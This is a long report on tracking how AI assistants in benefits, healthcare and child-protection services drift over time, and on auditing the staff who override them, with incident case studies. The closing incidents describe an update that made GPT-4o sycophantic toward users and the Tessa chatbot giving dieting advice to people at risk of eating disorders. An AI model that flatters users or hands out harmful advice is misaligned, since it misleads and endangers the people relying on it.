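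A judge can also become less accurate without being updated. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for when a judge agrees less with human reviewers because of new kinds of cases or new policies. For example, after the SNAP age limit rose, an unchanged judge might have kept passing the old answer. A fixed set labelled under the old rules would not have revealed this, so the agency needs new human reviews as well.

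### How well the corrections work

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, tested several corrections on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbots' replies. For each of three pairs of chatbots, with 414 to 494 human votes per pair, they treated a random 10% of the votes as known and estimated the overall result, repeating this 1,000 times. A 90% confidence interval should contain the true value nine times in ten. For some pairs, the intervals from the raw judge scores never contained it, but the intervals from the weighted correction contained it about as often as they should.

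Those corrected intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. The usual formula would have given about 23 to 26 points from the 41 to 49 known votes alone, so the judges seem to have saved no human work. Lee and colleagues found much the same with their own correction on data from the same website. None of the seven judges they tested would have improved on a simple count of the human votes, although one did on another benchmark. A judge may do better at checking whether an answer states the right age limit, because preferences between chatbots are partly a matter of taste. An agency can test this on its own first few hundred reviews.

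The correction is needed even when the judge agrees closely with humans. In one of Arawjo's simulations of right-or-wrong marks, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 produced a false finding about 37% of the time, against an intended 5%. This can happen because a small bias is more likely to cause a false finding as the number of judged answers grows. If a new model writes longer answers and the judge wrongly faults 2% more of them, the difference between two months of 20,000 answers each is more than eight standard errors, which looks like certain proof of a decline.

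Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each version or condition. That may be enough for the statistics to work, but it is far too few to detect a modest change in a rare error. At an error rate of 8%, 30 reviews would contain two or three errors. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) extends the correction to repeated checks, so an agency can combine small batches of reviews into one ongoing alarm.

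### Quality-control reviews of benefits

Some agencies already check random samples of finished cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) describes how US states do this for SNAP, the food assistance program. Each month, a state draws a random sample of households receiving SNAP. Auditors re-examine the files, interview people again and collect new information about their circumstances. A payment counts as wrong if it differs from the correct amount by more than a tolerance ($56 in fiscal year 2024).

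These reviews are more thorough than marking an answer against a policy page, because they can uncover facts the caseworker never had. But the national results come late. USDA (2026) announced an error rate of 10.62% for fiscal year 2025 on 24 June 2026, almost nine months after that year ended. APHSA's *Fiscal Year 2025 SNAP Payment Error Rates* (2026), a statement from the association of state human services agencies, points out that the figure mostly describes the period before the 2025 law. The figure is therefore weak evidence of whether assistants or caseworkers have applied the new work rules correctly.

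The payment error rate also leaves out people who were wrongly refused, since the sample contains only households receiving benefits. It would not change if an assistant got many payments wrong by $50, and it combines mistakes by claimants, caseworkers and software. The individual reviews are more useful if the state links them to the assistant's log by case number. For each confirmed error, the state can then see what the assistant said and whether the caseworker followed it, which makes these reviews a good independent check on the agency's own marking.

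### Appeals

Not everyone who receives a wrong decision appeals, and the share who do can differ greatly between groups. In an invented example, people in group A appeal against 30% of wrong refusals and people in group B against 5%, and all these appeals succeed.

| | Wrong refusals, group A | Wrong refusals, group B | Total wrong refusals | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 60 | 40 | 100 | 20 |
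| Second year | 20 | 120 | 140 | 12 |

Wrong refusals rose by 40%, but successful appeals fell by 40%, because more of the errors affected people who seldom appeal. This could happen if an update improved an assistant's English answers but made its answers in another language worse. Successful appeals can also rise while the error rate stays the same, for example if a new legal advice centre helps more people to appeal. Appeals also reveal few overpayments, because hardly anyone appeals against a payment that is too high.

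Appeals are a poor measure of the error rate, but each successful appeal produces a reasoned decision that explains what went wrong. These decisions are especially useful for correcting reference answers when a tribunal reads a rule differently from the agency. The agency can also search its log for similar answers given to people who didn't appeal.

### Outcomes known only for some cases

An agency often learns whether a decision was right only if it acted on the case. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of a lender, which sees whether people repay only if it lends to them. Similarly, when an assistant picks out benefit claims for investigation, the agency learns whether a claim was correct only if it investigates that claim.

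Suppose an agency receives 1,000 claims each year, and 100 of them contain a serious mistake. In the first year the assistant flags 100 claims, and investigators find mistakes in 60. In the second it flags 50, and they find mistakes in 40. The share of correct flags has risen from 60% to 80%, but the number of missed mistakes has also risen, from 40 to 60. The agency can't see the second increase because it investigated only the flagged claims. Testing a replacement model only on those claims wouldn't show whether it catches the mistakes the assistant missed.

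Results from investigated cases are good evidence of how many flags were right. To estimate the misses, the agency must also check a random sample of unflagged claims. If it checked 200 of the 950 unflagged claims in the second year, it would expect to find about 13 misses, enough for a rough estimate. The same reasoning applies when caseworkers override the assistant, since the agency sees the result of only one of the two possible decisions.

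If a patient goes home after hospital triage and returns two days later with a serious illness, triage may have missed an emergency. But a patient who goes to another hospital, or dies at home, will not appear in the first hospital's count of return visits. Some who do return have a new problem or have become worse in a way nobody could have foreseen. Return visits are therefore most useful as a list of cases for clinicians to review, judging each one only on what the triage nurse could have known at the time.

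### Warnings that prevent the outcome they predict

A correct warning can look like a false alarm if staff act on it in time. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) uses the term "outcome performativity" for predictions that change the outcomes they are about. Suppose an assistant warns that 100 patients may deteriorate, and 50 of them would deteriorate without extra care. Among patients without a warning, 2% deteriorate.

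| Response to the warnings | Deteriorations prevented | Patients with a warning who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|
| Staff ignore them | 0 | 50% |
| Staff act on most of them | 40 | 10% |
| Staff act on nearly all of them | 49 | 1% |

The warnings are equally good in all three rows. In the last row, patients with a warning do better than those without one, so a simple comparison would suggest that the assistant picks the wrong people. If nurses came to trust the warnings over the first year, the apparent accuracy of the warnings would fall from 50% to 10%, and the hospital might replace a tool that was saving lives. Retraining the model on those outcomes would be even worse, because the model would then rate the patients who most need extra care as low risk.

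One remedy is a hold-out group whose care does not depend on the model's prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on such effects, notes that this is difficult for models that predict hospital readmission or death. Withholding a warning about a patient who may die would usually be unacceptable, though an agency could reasonably withhold a random share of reminders about missing paperwork. *Actions Have Consequences* proposes a randomised test before anyone trains a model, while people are still labelling the data. This test could warn a hospital that later outcomes will not reliably measure the model's accuracy.

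For cases where warnings cannot be withheld, the review also describes measures of performance under particular conditions instead of overall. A hospital might compare similar patients who received the same treatment, but staff choose treatments for reasons that the records may not contain. Clinicians can avoid this problem by reviewing a random sample of cases with and without warnings, using only the information available at the time. This measures whether the warnings were justified. The rate of deterioration among all patients is still the better guide to whether the service as a whole is keeping people safe.

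## What caseworkers' overrides reveal and how to audit them

When a caseworker rejects the assistant's suggestion, the log records an override. These records cost the agency nothing extra, and a rising override rate might seem to mean that the assistant has got worse. But the rate depends on the staff as well as the assistant:

override rate = (share of suggestions that are wrong × share of those that staff override) + (share that are right × share of those that staff override).

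In this invented example, both the assistant and the staff have changed after a year.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions that are wrong | 10% | 20% |
| Wrong suggestions that staff override | 70% | 40% |
| Right suggestions that staff override | 5% | 4% |
| Override rate | 11.5% | 11.2% |
| Suggestions that are wrong and accepted | 3% | 12% |

The override rate is almost the same, but staff now accept four times as many wrong suggestions. The assistant makes twice as many mistakes, which raises the override rate, but staff catch a smaller share of them, which lowers it. Reviewing only the overridden cases would make things look better still, because the share of overrides that were justified has risen from 61% to 71%. Among accepted suggestions, the share that were wrong has risen from 3.4% to 13.5%.

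Overriding a correct suggestion also does harm. If an override always turns a correct suggestion into a wrong decision and a wrong suggestion into a correct decision, 7.5% of decisions were wrong in the first year and 15.2% in the second.

When the override rate changes, the cause is still unclear. A rise from 11.5% to 17% could mean that the share of wrong suggestions has nearly doubled, or that staff now reject 11% of correct suggestions instead of 5%. The first would require fixing the assistant, and the second would require talking to staff.

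### How often staff catch wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's advice even when available information shows that it is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice, as did the caseworker who told a 58-year-old that SNAP's time limit didn't apply to her. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to ignore good advice.

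The most relevant evidence for benefits work is the trial with 125 Los Angeles caseworkers that Chen and colleagues summarise in their report on Nava's chatbot. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trial in detail. The researchers wrote 770 multiple-choice questions about SNAP in California, based on mistakes that quality auditors often find, and had two experts confirm each answer. Each caseworker answered 45 questions from a subset of these. A control group of 31 saw no suggestions. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers decided in advance how many suggestions would be wrong, from none to 21, so the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53% to 100%.

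Caseworkers without suggestions got 49% of the questions right. Those with the least accurate chatbots (53% to 73%) got 57%, and those with the most accurate (96% to 100%) got 76%. Suggestions helped on average, but wrong ones lowered caseworkers' accuracy a lot. There was both a right and a wrong suggestion for 35 questions, so their effects could be compared. The last column below, calculated from the study's figures, gives the accuracy a chatbot would need for caseworkers to do as well with it as without it.

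| Questions | Caseworkers right, no suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 18.5% | 36% |

On hard questions, even a poor chatbot is better than none. On easy ones, a fall in the chatbot's accuracy from 90% to 80% would make caseworkers slightly less accurate than they would be on their own. The 81% figure is rough because only four of the 35 questions were easy. The researchers also sorted questions by how well the control group had done on them, which overstates that group's accuracy on the easy ones.

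Caseworkers reported following about 70% of the chatbot's suggestions, and this share did not differ significantly with the chatbot's quality. If staff override about 30% of both right and wrong suggestions, the override rate stays at about 30% however often the assistant is wrong, and the agency would learn nothing about drift from it.

Asking staff for their opinion would have worked no better. Caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost uncorrelated with its actual accuracy (0.04). In the Colorado unemployment trial, Magesh and colleagues found that all eight adjudicators considered the drafting tool useful, although it saved them no measurable time and did not improve their drafts on average.

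Wrong suggestions may mislead people less easily at work than they did in the Los Angeles study. The researchers asked participants not to look anything up, and chose the most plausible wrong suggestion they had for each question. The participants worked for non-profits that help people with a dozen or more programmes, so they probably knew less about SNAP than the state employees who decide claims. On the other hand, they did not have a queue of clients waiting.

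Experienced specialists can also be misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

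Explanations do not reliably prevent over-reliance on AI. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce that loss. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. This suggests that a benefits assistant should link to the exact paragraph of the policy manual rather than give a general account of its reasoning.

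### Overrides in child protection

Two studies of predictive tools in American child protection followed staff making real decisions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, they could see a risk score from 1 to 20. The software labelled the highest-risk cases "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated. The county later discovered that a fault had given the model some wrong inputs, so some of the displayed scores were wrong.

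De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the scores workers had seen. Workers overrode 34% of all "mandatory" labels by not investigating, and 43% of the labels that were wrong. They did better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with around 30% of the others.

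These figures are more encouraging than the Los Angeles ones, but "wrong" here means only that the displayed label differed from the recalculated one. A family with a wrong label might still have needed a visit, and the faults were often small. Still, investigators' later decisions support the workers' judgement. Among investigated cases in the same range of scores, more than half of those whose score had been too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

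De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons why the workers caught errors. They could still see the original records, including information the model had received incorrectly, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. As new people join who have never worked without the tool, staff could catch a smaller share of its wrong suggestions, even if the model does not change. An agency can check for this by comparing the share caught by staff who joined before the launch with the share caught by those who joined after.

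*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a trial in which a risk-scoring tool seems to have helped even though staff did not follow its scores closely. Teams of about five social workers in a Colorado county decided which families to investigate, and the trial randomly assigned whether they could see a household's risk score. It covered 4,681 children over 17 months. Where scores were available, hospital admissions for children's injuries were 21% lower, a result just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also fell (p = 0.046).

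The teams consulted the score in at least 73% of decisions but investigated high-scoring families no more often than before. Their notes suggest that the score, which summarised the family's history but did not include the new allegation, prompted them to discuss how the two fitted together. A manager who counted every departure from the score as a fault and pressed staff to comply might have undone the benefit. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the score would have done alone.

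This argument applies less to questions with one right answer. Someone either is or isn't subject to the SNAP time limit, and a caseworker who rejects a correct answer about it has usually made a mistake. So before an agency interprets an override rate, it should decide whether the assistant's suggestion is meant to settle the question or only to inform the caseworker's decision.

### Re-deciding accepted and overridden cases

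To use the formula, an agency needs both override shares, so someone has to work out which suggestions were wrong. Reviewers can draw random samples of accepted and overridden cases and decide each one again from the file, under the rules that applied at the time. They should do this without seeing the suggestion or the caseworker's decision, because otherwise automation bias could affect the audit as well.

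Suppose the assistant made 10,000 suggestions in the second year of the opening example.

| | Suggestions | Reviewed | Suggestion was wrong | Estimated wrong in total | Estimated right in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 1,120 | 200 | 143 | 800 | 320 |
| Accepted | 8,880 | 200 | 27 | 1,200 | 7,680 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 170 | 2,000 | 8,000 |

Staff overrode 800 of 2,000 wrong suggestions, or 40%, and 320 of 8,000 right ones, or 4%. The margin of error on the 40% is about 9 percentage points. In the first year, the same audit would have given 70% with a margin of about 16 points, because the 200 accepted cases would have included only about seven wrong suggestions. Reviewing 300 accepted and 100 overridden cases would have reduced this margin to 13 points. The fall from 70% to 40% is large enough to detect with either mix, but detecting a fall from 70% to 60% would take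 many more reviews.

A project at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County illustrates why accepted cases are worth auditing. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) re-examined 188 debt cases that the court had decided in the creditor's favour by default. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, and another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. They also found that 32% needed correction before judgment, mostly for technical errors. The court had made these decisions before the researchers' AI tool was introduced. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt cases there, so complaints would have revealed few of the errors.

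The method depends on reviewers being able to agree. In the court project, three law students checked each case against detailed written guidelines, and the majority view counted. Pairs of students agreed moderately to substantially, with a kappa between 0.50 and 0.77 on the five requirements where it could be calculated. Reviewers can agree much less on clinical judgements. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), ten annotators rated the same 50 decisions by AI systems, and their kappa was only 0.28 on whether a decision contained an error and 0.04 on whether it was unacceptable. All 50 decisions came from a list of presumed errors, and such a uniform set tends to lower kappa. Even so, an audit of triage decisions could face similar disagreement.

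Even a small error rate among reviewers can distort the result. If reviewers wrongly fault 3% of correct suggestions, the first-year audit would show that staff overrode 56% of wrong suggestions instead of 70%. Most of the extra errors that staff appeared to miss would be correct suggestions they had accepted. A second reviewer should therefore check every accepted suggestion that the first reviewer marks as wrong.

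The agency also needs a rule for overrides based on new information. If a client mentions on the phone that she has started work, the caseworker may rightly override a suggestion that was correct on the facts the assistant had. Reviewers can mark these overrides separately, since they are not evidence about the assistant's accuracy.

### First views and reasons

When a caseworker accepts a suggestion, she may have already agreed with it, or she may have abandoned a correct view. The agency can tell these cases apart by asking staff to record their own answer before they see the assistant's.

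*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) used this design with medical experts who judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%. Across 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The 38 harmful switches are 7% of all assessments, but they could only happen when the advice was wrong, so their share of the assessments with wrong advice must be higher.

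Asking caseworkers to record a first view before they see the assistant's recommendation takes time and changes the behaviour being measured. *Trusting the Tool* notes that asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance. That is a good reason to require this step for high-risk decisions, but the results will be better than in cases without it. For monitoring, the agency could ask for a first view in a random 5% of cases and compare harmful switches from one quarter to the next. This would not be feasible in urgent triage if typing an answer delayed care.

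Reasons for overrides are easier to collect. A menu of five or six codes is enough, such as "rule out of date", "missed a fact in the file", "misunderstood the question", "new information from the client" and "other". If "rule out of date" rose suddenly after a reform, engineers would know to check the document index before anyone had reviewed a sample. Codes can also show how common a reported problem is. *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a member of Congress said some employees of the Department of Veterans Affairs had reported incorrect information from claims-processing tools. With reason codes, the department could have said how often this happened and on which topics.

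Staff in a hurry will tend to pick the first reason code on the list, so the software should vary the order. More importantly, wrong suggestions that staff accept have no reason code, so the codes help to find the cause of errors that someone noticed, but not how many went unnoticed.

When a tool drafts text, caseworkers can override it partly by editing the draft or entirely by discarding it. Magesh and colleagues compared the Colorado tool's drafts with what adjudicators finally submitted. The adjudicators left 22% of drafts unchanged and discarded about 1%. Reviewers clearly preferred the edited versions, so the edits were improvements and not just cosmetic. If the unchanged share rose from 22% to 50% over a year, that would mean either that the drafts had improved or that the adjudicators had stopped reading them closely. A blind comparison of edited and unedited drafts could show which.

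### Training cases with known errors

The agency can more directly measure the share of wrong suggestions that staff catch if it knows in advance which ones are wrong. It can do this in training, using past or invented cases so that no real claimant is at risk. The principles of oversight in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) include training with known-wrong cases, so the same exercises can train staff and measure how many errors they catch.

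Suppose 30 caseworkers each work through 40 training cases, ten of which contain a wrong suggestion. If they catch 70% of the 300 wrong suggestions, the margin of error is a little over 5 percentage points, and somewhat wider in practice because one person's answers tend to be similar. That is more precise than the blind review above. The agency can also give the same cases to different offices, so that differences between their clients don't affect the comparison.

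The detection rate measured in training will probably be too high. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) warns that planted errors can have this effect. People in training know they are being tested, and they may search more carefully when a quarter of suggestions are wrong than when a tenth are. Invented errors may also be too obvious. The agency can reduce this last problem by using wrong suggestions that its assistant actually made and a caseworker accepted. Even then, the change in the detection rate from one exercise to the next is more informative than the rate itself, and each exercise needs new cases of similar difficulty.

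A real fault lets the agency run a similar test under working conditions. De-Arteaga and colleagues could do their analysis only because Allegheny County was open about its software error. When an agency discovers that its assistant has used an outdated page for two months, it can look up everyone who received the wrong answer in that time and count how many rejected it. This takes few resources, and staff could not have known about the test.

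### Cases without suggestions

Overrides cannot show how staff would have decided without the assistant. To find out, the agency has to withhold suggestions in a random sample of cases and have the same blind reviewers assess the decisions. If staff make more mistakes with the assistant than without it, the assistant is doing harm even if its own accuracy hasn't changed. If decisions made without suggestions get worse over time, that would mean staff are losing skills or cases have become harder.

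The Colorado trial alternated weeks with and without the tool. This design compares each caseworker's decisions with and without it, which matters where some caseworkers are much better than others. Grimon and Mills instead assigned households, so that a family reported a second time stayed in the same group. Both designs can understate the assistant's effect, because staff may learn a rule from it and apply that rule when it is switched off.

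To audit overrides, a benefits office can have a caseworker answer some routine policy questions from the manual, as she did before the assistant was launched. A hospital can't withhold urgent warnings for the same purpose.

### Comparing offices and workloads

If one office overrides 5% of suggestions and another 15%, the second may have more careful staff, more suspicious staff, or local rules that the assistant gets wrong. Comparing the two offices' override rates on the same topics will narrow down the cause, but there can be too few suggestions for a reliable comparison. In Nava's 14-week pilot, about 40 caseworkers at six organisations each asked the chatbot an average of 14 questions, or roughly 90 per organisation. An override rate of 11% based on 90 suggestions has a margin of error of more than 6 percentage points.

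Offices also differ in which questions staff ask the assistant. Nava PBC reports that some caseworkers in the pilot did not open the chatbot because they felt they already knew the answer or preferred to check the official website. Others helped clients with benefits only once or twice a month and forgot the chatbot existed. These cases produce neither an acceptance nor an override. If staff ask only about what they don't know, they will catch fewer wrong suggestions even if they are as careful as before. In the Los Angeles trial, caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion answered 30% of easy questions correctly, but only 13% of hard ones.

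Workload is worth logging for the same reason. The agency can record how many cases each caseworker handled that day and compare the share of wrong suggestions caught in busy and quiet weeks. It should check how severe the errors are, as well as how many there are. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change how often experts abandoned a right answer for a wrong one, but their estimates in those cases were further from the truth under time pressure.

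### Objections from staff and managers

Caseworkers may see an audit of their overrides as surveillance, and there is evidence that being watched affects how people use AI. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelance workers to categorise images. They gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation, and could then change their answer. All of them knew that an evaluator would see their accuracy and help decide who would get better-paid work. For some, the evaluator would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. These workers switched in 26.2% of cases and were 76.4% accurate, compared with 30.5% and 79.1% for those whose switches stayed private.

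Under the same pressure, staff in a benefits office would override good suggestions to look independent, which would distort the measurement as well as the decisions. Promising that managers will be fair may not be enough. The workers in Almog's study knew the evaluator had been told to consider only expected accuracy, and they still held back from relying on the AI. When Almog later asked some of them to evaluate others, they marked people down for relying on the AI, even though their own pay depended only on choosing someone accurate.

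It is safer if managers never see individual override rates. Auditors can hold the records by name, report results for teams, and offer training to anyone who accepts nearly everything the assistant suggests. Staff should still face scrutiny, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which accountability to others reduced automation bias. The agency can keep override rates from managers and still hold people responsible for the quality of their decisions, whether or not they used the assistant. It also has to look at its other targets. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that staff need to be able to override without throughput measures harming their careers. If an override takes five extra minutes and the agency ranks people by cases closed, staff have an incentive to accept the assistant's suggestions.

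The time an audit takes is a harder objection to answer. The students in the court project took an average of 14 minutes to check a case. At that speed, 400 cases with two reviewers each would take about 187 hours, more than a month's work for one person. But an audit adds little work if the agency already reviews 400 random answers to estimate its live error rate, because it can draw them separately from accepted and overridden cases and weight the results. A quarterly audit would be enough for most services, with an additional one after a model change or a large turnover of staff.

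Planting errors in live cases is ethically hard to justify, because a family could lose its food benefits if even one got through. If staff miss 30% to 60% of wrong suggestions, as in the opening example, somebody would have to intercept every planted error before it reached a claimant. Live cases may be the only way to see how carefully people check when they are tired and busy, but the assistant's own mistakes already provide that evidence. When the agency plants errors in training, it should tell staff that some suggestions will be wrong, without saying which, and explain the results afterwards.

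### Review capacity

This assumes that someone has time to check the assistant's suggestions. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the government no longer had the resources. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that he wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back. Rojas was talking about AI agents in IT, not about benefit claims. He would let them run alone only with minimal privileges, a sound risk framework and continuous monitoring. An adviser from Customs and Border Protection at the same event supported keeping humans in the loop. Still, the USDA also runs SNAP, and staff shortages affect casework too.

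Attorneys at the Los Angeles court review every request for default judgment in debt cases, but they have too little time to read the files. The court receives up to 30,000 requests a year, and its attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each, although a file has about 55 pages and the law sets more than a dozen requirements. Reviewing 30,000 requests takes 2,000 hours at that pace and would take about 7,000 at the students' 14 minutes per case.

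AI can make such checks faster. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that tests each legal requirement and cites the passages that support its conclusion. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The students had more time than court staff do, so the gain under a four-minute limit is unknown. A court that cut staff because of the time saved would lose much of the benefit.

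Another option is to check fewer suggestions more carefully. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes a method for finding the fewest checks that keep the share of undetected errors below a chosen limit, using a confidence score for each decision to choose which to check. But the method assumes that a check always catches the error. In the second year of the opening example, staff looked at every suggestion and still missed 60% of the errors, so choosing different cases to check could not have lowered that share unless the checking itself improved.

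Suppose caseworkers spend four minutes checking each of 10,000 suggestions and catch 40% of the wrong ones. In slightly less time, they could spend 13 minutes on each of the 3,000 riskiest suggestions. If those contained 70% of the errors and caseworkers caught 90% of them, they would catch 63% of all errors. The remaining time would allow about 75 random checks among the other 7,000 suggestions, in case the risk ranking drifts too.

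*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* estimates how much the quality of checking matters when AI flags possible payment errors for staff to correct. The simulation starts from an AI that flags 80% of detectable errors and staff who successfully correct 80% of the real errors it flags. If either rate falls to 60% while the other stays at 80%, 17 jurisdictions reach the target for payment errors using AI flags alone. With ordinary reviews added, 25 jurisdictions reach it when the AI's rate falls and 24 when the staff's does. An agency that pays for a better model but gives its staff less time to act on the flags could therefore correct no more errors than before.

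If an audit finds that staff catch very few wrong suggestions and the agency can't give them more time, it should treat the assistant's error rate as the service's error rate. An assistant that is wrong 10% of the time may be acceptable if staff catch 70% of its mistakes. Without effective checking, the agency has to decide whether it would have launched the assistant to make those decisions alone.

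## Recorded incidents and how each came to light

Public bodies have published very little about drift in their language-model assistants. The better-documented incidents come from a charity's chatbot, two AI companies, a hospital scoring tool and two benefits systems that ran on ordinary automation. All of them include evidence of a change over time, so they show how long a change can last and who notices it. The person who noticed was usually a user, a nurse or a journalist.

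### A chatbot that gained generative answers

Tessa was a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a non-profit, put it on its website in February 2022. The version its designers had tested could send only prewritten replies. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, describe how seven reviewers read its conversations every month from December 2019 to May 2020. The reviewers covered 52,129 comments from users and about 105,000 replies, in at most 60 hours altogether. When one user wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends, Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" The team rewrote such replies. From March 2020 the reviewers found only minor errors.

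In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a feature that used generative AI to write new answers. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass's chief executive called it part of a "systems upgrade" that NEDA's contract covered, while NEDA's chief executive said that nobody had told NEDA.

In late May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa, NEDA's chatbot. It told her she could lose one to two pounds a week with a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. NEDA initially dismissed her claims, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice*, but took Tessa down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after she sent screenshots. By then the generative feature had been in place for between 5 and 17 months.

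In October 2022, seven months before Tessa was withdrawn, the head of another eating-disorder organisation complained to NEDA that the chatbot was telling people to avoid "unhealthy" snacks. Cass said this was a prewritten reply, but the designers denied writing it. If the designers were right, NEDA already had evidence that Tessa no longer followed the script they had tested.

VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023) reports that, according to NEDA's chief executive, 5,289 people had used Tessa and 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages were off-message. That is about 25 messages, and a random sample of 400 would have had a 67% chance of containing none of them. Reading all the messages would have been feasible, however, since 25,000 would have taken about ten hours at the designers' earlier pace.

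A simple automatic check would have worked even better. The approved version of Tessa could send only prewritten text, so software could have compared each outgoing message with a list of approved messages. The list would have had to include Cass's own general modules, such as the one for users in crisis. A single message not on the list would have shown that Tessa had changed, even if the message was harmless.

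### An update that did well in its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), results on the company's fixed test sets generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the positive results from users.

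OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial but together caused the problem. One change added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial with users relied partly on the same ratings, so it was poorly suited to detecting this side effect.

By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, though that figure doesn't show how many received sycophantic answers.

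Three days is fast, but an agency whose staff used ChatGPT could have missed the episode. A probe set run every Wednesday would have tested the old version on both 23 April and 30 April. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle.

A test on the right day might still have found nothing if it contained only neutral questions. A sycophantic model may correctly state that SNAP's time limit applies at 58, yet agree with a claimant who writes, "I'm 58, so the limit can't apply to me, right?" An agency can ask each question both ways and track the difference between the two scores. User satisfaction would be a poor substitute for this measure because it could rise as the answers got worse.

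### Faults that affected only some requests

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that answers had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's explanation. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 during the worst hour, on 31 August. Misconfigured servers corrupted some output from Sonnet 4 and two larger models for periods of a few days to just over a week. A compiler bug affected a smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks.

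Anthropic's incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the first fault to 5 August. The complaints at first looked like normal variation. Each fault caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the reports did not point to a single cause. Anthropic published the notice on 9 September, 35 days after the first fault, and thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it find the bugs. It later promised more sensitive evaluations and quality checks in more places.

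A snapshot would not have protected an agency from these faults, because they arose in the systems that ran the models.

The share of requests affected determines whether a probe set could have found the problem. Suppose a fault spoils half the answers it touches, and the assistant is normally right 90% of the time. If the fault touches 16% of requests, accuracy falls by about 7 percentage points, which a paired comparison of 275 questions would probably detect. If it touches 1%, accuracy falls by less than half a point, and the same comparison would almost certainly miss it. Anthropic's 16% was a one-hour peak, so a test run on another day would have had a smaller effect to detect.

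Hourly log-probability tests would have had a similar problem. If 16% of requests were affected all day, about 4 of the 24 replies would come from a faulty server, so the daily average would move by only about a sixth of the change in those replies. To detect such faults, an agency should also look for single replies far outside the usual range.

### A government chatbot whose answers changed within hours

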